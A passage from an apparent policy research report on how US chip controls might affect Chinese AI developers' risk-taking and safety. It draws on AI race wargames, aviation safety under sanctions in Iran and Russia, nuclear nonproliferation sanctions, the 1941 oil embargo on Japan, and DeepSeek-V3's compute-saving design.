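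Teams about to lose had options that the race models leave out. In quite a few games, the runner-up launched a cyberattack or a military attack to stop the leader from deploying its system. Even more often, teams stole model weights or research secrets. A team that is behind and can steal the leader's work doesn't have to choose between giving up and cutting corners on safety, but it may still end up with a system it knows less about and has not tested. Attacks made the games more dangerous for everyone, because they destroyed data centres and safety research and gave teams a reason to deploy in a hurry.

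Teams tended to neglect safety even when chips were not scarce. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay their most advanced system over safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Companies often told governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research into capability and turned to safety only near the end. Teams that were winning did this too, so falling behind cannot be the whole explanation. The structure of the game may also contribute, since a team in the last turn has no later turns in which to benefit from waiting. Some teams did agree to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

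Players in the role of the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States, and both groups were more careful than those playing companies. This is weak evidence about China, because most sessions took place in the United States, Britain or elsewhere in Europe, and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones.

The facilitators' account has other weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge. The three of them helped to design the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual and then wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built some of the results into the rules, for example by making governments fall behind the companies unless the governments acted early. However, at least 39 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do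 so. The games are better evidence of what a competitor that has fallen behind might try than of how likely it is to try it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that runners-up attacked because they thought the leader's victory threatened their existence, which is very high enmity in the terms of the race models. The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that lets each side keep its independence and form of government whoever wins. Such an agreement would make defeat less frightening for a laggard without giving it any chips, but players found it hard to make one that both sides could trust. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

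## Sanctions and safety standards in aviation and nuclear programmes

Civil aviation can show what happens to safety after a country has gone years without an important input, which games and short experiments can't. Iran and Russia both lost legal access to Western aircraft parts and kept flying Western aircraft. Their experience helps show whether a country that loses inputs can stay as safe as before, even if it wants to. It provides little evidence about whether countries that are behind in a race take more risks, because flying worn-out airliners doesn't help a country win a race.

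### Fewer flights and poorer upkeep

Sanctions can affect accidents in two opposite ways. *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), a study of industrial accidents, compares sanctions to a recession. Companies produce less, so they have fewer chances of an accident, but they also earn less, so they spend less on safety. The study finds that accident damage rises under sanctions only in countries that are not democracies. Its explanation is that elected governments have more reason to enforce safety rules, because voters can remove them.

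The same two effects apply to airlines. If sanctions cut the number of flights by a fifth and raise the risk of each flight by a quarter, the number of accidents stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), although every passenger is in more danger. Accidents per flight therefore measure safety better than total accidents.

McLean and Whang (2019), in *Economic Sanctions and Government Spending Adjustments*, found that governments under sanctions also spend less on preparing for natural disasters, and that disasters then kill more people and cause greater financial losses. Sanctions usually do little damage to the economy as a whole, but governments still cut disaster preparation because it has a low political priority. Sanctions can thus reduce safety by changing how a government chooses to spend its money, as well as by limiting its access to parts.

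Iran, Russia and China are all in the group of countries where the 2020 study's results suggest more accidents. But both studies concern economic sanctions in general, whereas chip controls do not target most of China's economy.

### Iran's ageing fleet

Iran has been under various US sanctions since 1980. In 2019 the Washington Institute, a US think tank, counted 156 of Iran's roughly 300 aircraft in operation, with the rest idle for lack of parts. In December 2025 Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, carried a report that about 60 percent of passenger aircraft were idle and that the fleet's average age was about 28 years.

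Airlines keep the remaining aircraft flying with parts stripped from idle ones or smuggled in. According to INSS (2025), an Israeli security institute, Iran also smuggles in whole aircraft, because a country of its size depends on them for civilian and military transport. A part taken from an identical aircraft may be good, but a mechanic can't always tell how old a part is or whether it is genuine, especially if it came through a chain of front companies.

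The embargo also covers things that pilots and controllers use. *ICAO Paradigm Shift Towards Civil Aviation Embargoes* (2022), a paper Iran's government wrote for the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), lists navigation and communication systems, fuel at foreign airports, and airway manuals and maps. It also reports that a 2005 ICAO mission found that the US embargo had endangered safety in Iran.

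ICAO regularly audits how well states supervise their airlines. Iran Civil Aviation Authority's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2024) gives the results of the latest audit, from 2022. Iran scored 73.4 percent overall, with large differences between areas:

| What ICAO audited | Iran's score |
|---|---|
| Aviation law | 95% |
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 78% |
| Qualified technical staff | 61% |
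| Flight operations | 59% |
| Inspection of airlines and other licence holders | 59% |
| Resolving safety problems | 49% |

Airworthiness is one of Iran's better scores, even though a shortage of parts should harm it most. But the audit measures the regulator's work, so a country with a worn-out fleet could still score well on airworthiness. Iran scores worst on inspection and on follow-up to the problems inspectors find. The authority blames a lack of qualified staff, which foreign parts would not fix, although long isolation may have made such staff harder to train and keep.

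Iran's commercial aviation accident rate is high. The plan gives two accident totals for 2016 to 2023, 10 and 16, without explaining the difference, and reports about 2.29 million aircraft movements. If each flight counts as two movements, a take-off and a landing, that is about 9 to 14 accidents per million flights. The world rate in 2025 was about 2.2, based on the 85 accidents and 38 million flights in ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of aircraft. The plan gives only eight-year totals, so it doesn't show whether Iran's rate has been rising or falling.

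### Russia since 2022

Russia is a better test than Iran because the change was sudden. Sanctions imposed after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine stopped Russian airlines from buying parts and maintenance for their Airbus and Boeing jets through normal channels. A rise in accidents soon afterwards would be clearer evidence of the sanctions' effect than Iran's long record.

Sanctions have so far most clearly affected the number of usable aircraft. In June 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant found 130 of 673 aircraft out of use at 11 airlines that carry over 90 percent of passengers, as HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026) reported. The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* (2026) reports that some airlines smuggle parts to keep the rest flying, while the government pays large subsidies and in 2023 legalised stripping aircraft for spares. Officials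 still expect to retire more than 300 aeroplanes and 200 helicopters in the coming years. Salisbury's *Wings Still Clipped?* (2025) similarly finds that, across military and civil aviation, Russia has struggled to obtain electronics and machine tools but has kept its aircraft in the air.

Deaths from air accidents in Russia have not clearly risen since 2022, according to data on larger civilian aircraft that The Moscow Times obtained from JACDEC, a German company that tracks airline safety. Accidents killed about 30 people a year on average over the past decade, compared with 71 a year between 2000 and 2010. The number of aircraft destroyed has stayed about the same, but technical incidents, such as engine failures and fires, have increased to an average of 66 a year since 2022. JACDEC's chief executive thinks a lack of certified parts and more open reporting could each explain some of the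 increase.

The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025) reports a much worse count from Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian news outlet in exile. The outlet found more than 800 equipment faults that led to a cancelled flight or an emergency landing between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same months of 2024. But an airline that cancels a flight because of a fault is being careful. The increase means that aircraft are breaking down more often or that more breakdowns become public, but it doesn't show that crews take off in unsafe aircraft.

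Accident rates don't settle the question either. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) reports 1.6 accidents per million departures for Russia from 2020 to 2024, compared with 2.0 for ICAO's member states. That average includes two years before the sanctions and relies on the government's own figures. Rates for single years vary too much to reveal a moderate change. For example, Russia and other post-Soviet states together had 0.8 fatal crashes per million departures in 2018, 2.3 in 2019 and none in 2020, all before the sanctions, according to figures cited by Russia Matters, a Harvard project.

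ICAO has not sent auditors to check either. Its last full visit was in 2014 and 2015, when Russia scored 80.69 percent. Since 2022 ICAO has marked Russia with a "red flag" because many leased aircraft appear on both Russian and foreign registers, so it is unclear whether their airworthiness certificates are valid. Russia calls the flag political.

In 2025, Russia asked ICAO for relief from sanctions on aircraft parts that it called critical for flight safety, while also citing its accident rate to show that its aircraft were safe, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Calls On UN Aviation Body to Lift Sanctions* (2025). A government under sanctions has reason to stress the danger when it wants parts and to play it down when it defends its regulator, so neither claim is good evidence without outside data.

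### Management, war and weak regulators

War, as well as sanctions, causes accidents in these countries. Iran's safety plan lists 242 deaths in commercial aviation from 2016 to 2023, in two accidents. In 2018 an airliner flew into a mountain, killing 66 people. In January 2020 Iran's own military shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176. Almost three-quarters of the deaths were therefore unrelated to shortages of spare parts.

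Poor management also plays a part. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* examines the helicopter crash that killed President Ebrahim Raisi in May 2024. The helicopters took off despite a forecast of bad weather, and Raisi travelled in the one that was apparently the worst equipped for it. It seems to have had no working emergency locator, although suppliers in many countries sell them, and rescuers took 18 hours to find the wreck. These details support the article's claim about that crash but not the broader claim in its title, since the same institute had earlier blamed a lack of parts for grounding half the fleet.

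Russia's safety problems also began before the sanctions. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) found that more people had died in Russian plane crashes over the previous 23 years than in those of any other country. The crash that prompted the latest alarm shows how hard it is to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes. In July 2025 a Soviet-built Antonov An-24, reportedly 50 years old, crashed near Tynda in the Far East, killing all 48 people on board. Oleksandr Laneckij, an aviation consultant, told The Moscow Times that aircraft of that age would probably no longer be flying without sanctions. But he also said that many remote airports can't handle newer jets, which would have kept old aircraft in service anyway. Investigators were considering both pilot error and a technical fault.

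Some of the danger comes from lost information and the war rather than from broken parts. Pilots and engineers told The Insider, another Russian outlet in exile, that crews often do pre-flight calculations by hand and check the weather on public websites. Crews have also switched off collision-avoidance systems because of problems with satellite navigation.

The regulator's actions suggest that Russia still gives some weight to safety. After an audit in early 2026, it restricted Azur Air's licence over delays and cancellations caused by equipment problems, and required the airline to reduce its schedule and carry out maintenance checks, according to CAPA's *Russia FAVT lifts Azur Air AOC restrictions*. It later lifted the restrictions. It has also grounded Angara, the airline whose Antonov crashed, and ordered a year of checks on 51 regional airlines. Steven Harris, a historian of Russian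 aviation, gives officials some credit for this but suspects the state may also want to take over small airlines.

*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* separates possible causes more systematically, using data on 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. Profitable airlines had fewer accidents, and so did airlines with qualified directors and stable leadership. Sanctions could therefore make flying more dangerous just by making airlines less profitable, but a badly run airline would be dangerous even without sanctions.

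The other study, *The effect of an embargo, sanctions and culture on safety climate*, draws on 28 interviews about aircraft maintenance in one country in the Middle East and North Africa. Pilbeam (2022), in *How should we assess safety climate in aviation maintenance?*, explains that the usual surveys of safety attitudes overlook outside pressures such as embargoes and sanctions. Interviews can show how an embargo affects daily work, but without a comparison country they can't measure how much of the weakness in safety comes from the embargo rather than from local habits.

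The evidence suggests that losing access to parts makes aircraft less reliable and that airlines cope largely by flying fewer of them. It is still unproven that each remaining flight in Russia has become more likely to end in a fatal crash. Iran's flights are more dangerous than average, but its regulator and its military share the blame with sanctions.

### Licences for safety parts

If sanctions make a country less able to maintain safety, exempting safety goods should restore some of that ability. The US has long let Iran apply for case-by-case licences for goods and services that make its civil aviation safer. The Washington Institute reports that Iran often didn't apply. The institute attributes this to hostility to the United States and the airlines' role in carrying weapons to allies. It adds that Iranian officials and their relatives earned higher commissions by buying used parts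 through front companies.

Iran's behaviour in the nuclear negotiations complicates this account. According to Asia Times, its negotiators insisted that the 2015 agreement include a paragraph obliging the United States to license sales of passenger aircraft, parts and services, which suggests that Iran was interested in buying them legally. Iran could then have bought hundreds of airliners, but only three Airbus jets and thirteen ATR turboprops arrived before US sanctions returned in November 2018, according to another Washington Institute analysis. Permission to sell was of little use because international banks still considered Iran too risky and were reluctant to finance the deals.

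Aircraft at cruising height often pass only 1,000 feet above or below one another, so regional agencies check that their altimeters are accurate. *Unilateral Decisions Effects on International Civil Aviation and Global Air Navigation Plan*, Iran's paper for ICAO's 2025 assembly, reports that the lack of a US Treasury licence disrupted these checks on Iranian aircraft and worried other states in the region. An inaccurate altimeter endangers everyone in the same airspace, including passengers from countries that support the sanctions.

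Exemptions can also benefit airlines they weren't meant for. In September 2025 the US Treasury allowed Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, to buy Western parts and new aircraft. The Insider warned that Russian airlines could get parts through Belarus. Such parts would make Russian flights safer but also weaken the sanctions, and no licence can fully separate the two effects. The record doesn't show that exemptions fail in principle, since few of these goods ever reached the airlines legally.

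### Nuclear safety equipment

Nuclear programmes pose the same problem more acutely, because the countries best able to supply safety equipment often oppose the programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite US pressure and sanctions. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States began helping Pakistan guard its weapons. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million over six years on training and on equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors.

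The United States did not supply Pakistan with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. US officials debated supplying them and concluded that legal restrictions ruled it out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not a recognised nuclear power under the treaty. Pakistan also suspected that a US-made lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its warheads.

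Supporters of sharing argued that a stolen or wrongly used weapon would endanger everyone, whatever one thought of the programme. One serious argument against sharing was that a government that trusts its locks may feel able to spread its weapons over more bases or keep them ready for use, just as a safer aircraft may fly more often. Another was that the lock sits inside the weapon, so fitting it means exchanging design secrets. Guards, fences and detectors stay outside the weapon, which helps explain why the United States could supply them to a programme it opposed.

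An exemption for nuclear power stations led to a dispute about what counts as a safety good. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, generally barred sales to countries like India that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but it exempted supplies essential to the safe operation of existing plants. In 2001 Russia used this exemption to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station, although the United States and most other members objected.

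Cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China has shrunk as their rivalry has grown. The two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official contacts, according to NTI (2026), a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still meet, most recently at the centre in July 2026.

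### Airlines without parts and developers without chips

The comparison with AI works best for a developer's existing models. A Chinese company that loses chips can keep offering its current models to customers, much as an airline keeps flying its current fleet, but with less compute to test and monitor them. It could become less able to operate safely even if it remained just as willing. Russia's experience suggests that outsiders should look for small failures first, because disasters are too rare to show a change within a few years. Unlike an airline, which can ground a faulty aircraft, a developer can't recall an open-weight model once other people have copied it.

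A safety exemption would be harder to write for chips than for aircraft parts, because a brake disc fits only one type of aircraft, while a chip that runs safety tests can also train a stronger model. A US supplier could offer supervised computing time instead. A Chinese developer would then have to run an unreleased model on a rival's machines, and it might distrust the offer for the same reason that Pakistan distrusted US locks. Published tests and methods carry less of this risk, since a developer can use them without revealing its model.

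The biggest difference is that chip controls can also prevent a developer from building its next system, whereas aviation sanctions mainly affected the upkeep of aircraft that Iran and Russia already owned. An airline short of parts still flies, with fewer aircraft in worse condition, but a developer without enough chips to train a dangerous system has nothing dangerous to test or maintain, unless it finds a way to build one with fewer chips or copies someone else's.

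## Sanctions and risk-taking by governments

When a country cuts off something that a rival government needs for its security, that government can yield, give up its goal, or gamble on reaching the goal before its supplies run out. Two theories explain why it might accept odds that it would once have refused.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which describes how people judge risks, grew out of surveys of students and university staff. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, when a typical family in Israel had an income of about 3,000 a month. 80 percent of them chose a certain gain of 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent risk of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses more on average (3,200).

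In the theory, a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, is worth π(*p*) · *v*(*x*):

- *v*(*x*) is the value of a gain or loss, measured from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, but each further pound lost hurts less than the one before. Losing 4,000 is therefore less than a third worse than losing 3,000.
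- π(*p*) is the weight a person gives to the probability. It is mostly lower than *p*, but very small probabilities get too much weight.

The reference point matters most for a government under sanctions. Kahneman and Tversky describe someone who has lost 2,000 in a business venture and must now choose between a certain 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000. A person who has accepted the loss sees two possible gains and tends to take the certain one, while a person who hasn't sees a certain loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing nothing, and tends to gamble. They also prove that a barely acceptable bet becomes attractive after a loss the person has not accepted, provided the possible win is larger than that loss.

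A government that still regards its old position as normal can therefore be expected to take the most risk soon after a restriction, and less once it has adjusted. This prediction is less clear for AI because people tend to overrate small probabilities. A government that is behind would overrate a small chance of winning, which encourages it to gamble, but also a small chance of disaster, which discourages it. Kahneman and Tversky add that people sometimes ignore small chances of disaster.

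They also suggest that people stop seeking risk if they compare where each option would leave them, instead of what they would gain or lose. Officials who plan this way may gamble less than the survey respondents, who were answering for themselves with no real money at stake.

### Gambling for resurrection

A leader can also gamble without misjudging anything. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses foreign interventions, where a head of state knows much more than the public and can pursue aims that the public doesn't share. A leader who already expects to lose office would be little worse off if a gamble failed.

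Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending a failing war would do the country 20 units of harm and remove its leader from office. Fighting on would bring a 10 percent chance of victory with no harm and a 90 percent chance of a defeat that does 40 units of harm. That is 36 units of harm on average, so the country should stop. But the leader will lose office unless the country wins, and it can win only by fighting on.

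In the race models, a laggard with high enmity gambles because the whole country considers defeat nearly as bad as disaster. Here the gamble is bad for the country and good only for the person who decides. The head of a company close to bankruptcy can have the same incentive. Time may calm a government that is struggling to accept a loss, but it doesn't help a leader who would lose office by conceding, because that leader needs a way to concede and stay in office.

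### How often sanctions make governments yield

Researchers who study sanctions have mostly measured whether the target government made concessions, not whether it took more risks. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott assembled the best-known record, which covers 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the product was 9 or more. About a third of the cases (40) succeeded. The success rate was 52 percent for sanctions meant to destabilise a government and 25 percent for those seeking other major changes of policy.

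Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five, or 4 percent of all cases. By his count, force or the threat of force decided 18 of the others. In eight the target never made the concession, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear. In 1925, for example, the League of Nations rejected sanctions against Greece and sent warships, yet the case had been counted as a success for sanctions. Pape thinks most governments can resist sanctions because nationalism makes people willing to suffer, officials find substitutes, and rulers shift the economic harm onto their opponents.

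Elliott defended the original study in the same journal, and *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* continued the argument. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether they could work without force. When a military threat was the more credible explanation for an outcome, he therefore attributed the outcome entirely to the threat.

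Neither success rate applies directly to chip controls. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which hurt an economy until its government changes a policy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to slow an adversary's military progress. A strategic embargo is not coercive, because the target can't end it by conceding. Chip controls mostly fit that description. They come with no condition that China could meet to have them lifted, so China can only accept its position, find substitutes or take more risk.

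Even when a sanctioning country makes a demand, an adversary may refuse because conceding could weaken its position in later disputes. Iraq lost about half its national income to United Nations sanctions after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but did not leave until a military coalition drove it out. Israel faced much milder pressure in 1991, when the United States withheld guarantees for $10 billion in loans. The prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused to stop building settlements and lost the next election, and his successor agreed to freeze new ones.

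The political scientist Daniel Drezner attributes the difference to how much future conflict each target expects. An adversary expects the other side to use any concession against it in the next dispute, while an ally can concede and move on. Governments are also quickest to sanction adversaries, the countries least likely to give way. If Drezner is right, the United States could expect few concessions from China even if it attached a demand to its chip controls.

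Drezner also found that many disputes end before any sanctions begin, and that these produce larger concessions than disputes in which sanctions are imposed. The data that Pape and Elliott argued over were not designed to capture threats that worked at once. A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, covers both threats and sanctions in more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005.

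### Threats and sanctions against nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison to advanced AI in this research, because a government may see either as essential to its survival and outsiders control some of the inputs. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of a political scientist who has studied the change.

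Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, attributes much of the decline in new nuclear weapons programmes to the threat of US sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made this threat credible, which gave countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection a strong reason not to start a programme. Using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that dependent countries became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the laws passed.

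Sanctions did much less once a programme was running. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, report that they stopped only three of 22. A government that starts a programme despite the threat has usually decided that the bomb is worth the punishment. Miller finds two exceptions:

- The government did not expect sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan began before the new laws, and both gave way.
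- The sanctions cost more than the government expected, for example because many countries joined in. Miller explains the retreats of Iraq and, for a time, Iran in this way.

The South Korean and Taiwanese cases support the idea that threats matter more than economic damage. Hufbauer and colleagues estimated that sanctions cost South Korea nothing measurable and Taiwan 0.1 percent of national income. But whether the pressure on Taiwan counts as a success depends on the date. Pape counted the US pressure of 1976 as a failure because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop.

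The reviewers mostly accept Miller's argument, with reservations. Julia Macdonald notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their restrictions in the same years, so it is hard to say how much US threats achieved alone. Matthew Fuhrmann suspects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains part of the change, though Miller's result holds after accounting for membership. Andrew Coe points to the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to keep the bomb from spreading and worked with the United States to prevent it.

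### Pakistan, North Korea and Iran

Pakistan shows how the threat of sanctions can become less effective. The United States imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1977 and 1978, but gave the issue a low priority after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help. Offers of aid also failed, which Coe attributes to Pakistan expecting the aid whether or not it stopped the programme. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) uses case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can halt a running programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Pakistan eventually tested nuclear weapons in 1998. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the United States has not had to sanction a partner government over nuclear weapons since the Indian and Pakistani tests that year, which fits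 the view that partners are the easiest to deter.

North Korea depended far less on the United States, but it received American-backed shipments of fuel oil under a 1994 agreement that froze its plutonium production. The shipments stopped in late 2002, after the United States accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled international inspectors within weeks, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Losing the oil removed one of its few reasons to stay in the agreement, though it may have wanted to leave anyway, since the accusation came before the shipments stopped.

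Iran has both yielded to pressure and resisted it. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, but in 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law demanding an end to the sanctions, and in February 2021 Iran reduced inspectors' access under that law. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, under a new law passed after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began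 on 28 February 2026.

By November 2026 the agency lacked information about Iran's highly enriched uranium. It was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but had not let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported that Iran had told the agency talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack. The bombing probably did more than sanctions to end inspections, but the law of December 2020 shows that a government can also reduce transparency to press for an end to sanctions. A developer short of chips could similarly refuse outside safety tests to press for an end to restrictions on its compute.

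Miller (2024) argues in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that pressure on an adversary works only if the sanctioning country can both cause economic pain and credibly promise to end it. The United States has become worse at both, since its targets have learned to protect their economies and doubt its promises. In a commentary, Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and substantial, with government credit and guarantees for exporters. Iran's trouble financing new airliners after 2015 shows why permission to trade may not be enough.

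### The 1941 oil embargo on Japan

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the standard example of a government that gambled after being denied a resource. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He seems to have meant to let some oil through, but officials refused to release the money to pay for it, and from August Japan received none. Britain and the Dutch East Indies cut off trade as well.

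The United States had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Japan produced less than a tenth of what it used and had roughly 50 million barrels in stock. On 31 July Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito that the oil would last two years, or 18 months in a war, and that Japan would do better to strike first. When the emperor asked whether Japan would win a great victory, as it had against Russia in 1905, Nagano replied that he wasn't sure it would win at all. On 5 November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, warned an imperial conference that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

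Japan's leaders faced a choice like the one in Kahneman and Tversky's survey, between a certain loss and a gamble that might lead to a larger one. But they also had a military reason to fight early if war was coming. The United States had begun a huge naval building programme in 1940, and the Japanese navy expected to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about half by 1943.

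On 20 November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil. Six days later Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied with a proposal that Japan leave all of Indochina and China, where it had been fighting since 1937. Tojo's government treated this as an ultimatum, although the Japanese fleet was already on its way to Hawaii. Few Japanese leaders could have accepted such terms and kept their positions, or perhaps their lives, since army officers had assassinated politicians in the 1930s.

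Many historians object that the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion rather than its cause, and that Japan's aims had already made war likely. Michael Barnhart, for example, traces the conflict to army officers who had spent two decades trying to make Japan self-sufficient by controlling resources abroad. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, an imperial conference approved the advance to the south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

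The objection is strong, but the embargo still mattered. Japan's naval leaders had doubts about fighting the United States, and the shrinking oil stock made it harder to put off the decision. The embargo probably explains when Japan attacked better than it explains why the two countries fought at all. Chip controls create less of a deadline because chips, unlike oil, aren't used up, but a laboratory's position still gets worse as its rivals buy newer ones.

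### What separated yielding from gambling

Dependence alone doesn't predict how a government will respond when it is denied something. South Korea, which relied on American troops, gave up its nuclear weapons programme, while Japan, which relied on American oil, attacked the United States. South Korea could keep American protection by dropping the programme, so yielding left it about as secure as before. Hull's terms would have required Japan to give up most of what it had fought for since 1937.

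A sanctioned government is more likely to gamble if waiting weakens it, because it then faces a deadline. Japan had to act before its oil ran out and the American fleet grew. North Korea also took a great risk, but it had no such deadline. After the fuel shipments stopped, it spent almost four years preparing its first nuclear test.

A government that believes the denial is permanent may take more risks or fewer. It may take more because it no longer expects good behaviour to be rewarded, as Iran learned when sanctions returned in 2018 despite the nuclear agreement. But prospect theory suggests that people who have accepted a loss take fewer risks to reverse it. A government that expects to be short of chips for decades might work steadily on building its own, while one that hopes to overcome the controls next year might rush. The historical cases are too few, and differ in too many other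 ways, to show which effect is usually stronger.

### The cases that leave no record

These cases are also a biased sample. Fuhrmann compares sanctions to speeding fines, where counting tickets misses the drivers who slow down to avoid one. If US threats had also stopped 20 other governments from starting nuclear programmes, the success rate would have been 23 in 42 (55 percent) instead of 3 in 22 (14 percent). Nobody can list such governments with confidence, because most would have left no programme to find. Miller therefore inferred the effect by comparing more and less dependent countries before and after the laws changed.

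The same bias affects the evidence on gambling. Historians have written far more about Japan in 1941 than about governments that lost a supply, complained and adjusted. Anyone who starts from famous wars and looks back for an embargo will overestimate how often embargoes lead to war. A fair estimate would need a list of all governments that lost a vital input, including those that did nothing dramatic. For AI, the list would need to include laboratories that dropped a risky project because they lacked the chips, which they have little reason to announce.

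## Efficiency gains and copying by Chinese developers under chip controls

A developer short of chips can also do more with the ones it has, copy a rival's work, or find other suppliers. When an input is scarce, research shifts towards using less of it, which economists call induced innovation. John Hicks set out the idea in 1932 with labour as his main example, arguing that when wages rise, inventors look for machines that replace workers.

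The theory predicts that Chinese researchers shifted toward saving compute after the chip controls of October 2022, and did so more than American researchers. It doesn't predict the effect on safety, which depends on what developers do with the compute they save.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first US rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how the company's engineers fitted the model to the chip. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the main savings reduce the work or memory that each token needs:

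- Only part of the model is active for each token. The engineers split most of V3 into small networks called experts. In each layer built this way, a token passes through eight of 256 experts plus one that all tokens share, so 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are in use at a time. Training takes about 250 billion calculations per token, roughly a tenth as many as for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion parameters are all active.
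- The memory for attention is compressed. Attention is the step in which a model looks back at earlier tokens, and it stores numbers for each of them to avoid calculating them again. V3 stores a compressed version that takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip that holds 80.
- Much of the arithmetic is less precise. V3 does many of its calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they need. In trials on smaller models, this cost less than 0.25 percent in accuracy.

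DeepSeek made another design choice in direct response to the US rules. To comply with them, Nvidia had cut the speed at which H800 chips in the same machine exchange data from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Links between machines are slower still, so DeepSeek spread the experts over eight machines and limited each token to experts on at most four. The company's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000.

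### What the $5.6 million figure leaves out

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This figure is for V3, though commentators often attach it to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released a month later.

The figure covers only the final training of V3. According to the report, it excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes researchers' salaries, because it is based on a price per chip-hour. The saving in the final run was real, but a competitor starting from nothing could not have built V3 for that sum.

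### Whether chip controls caused the savings

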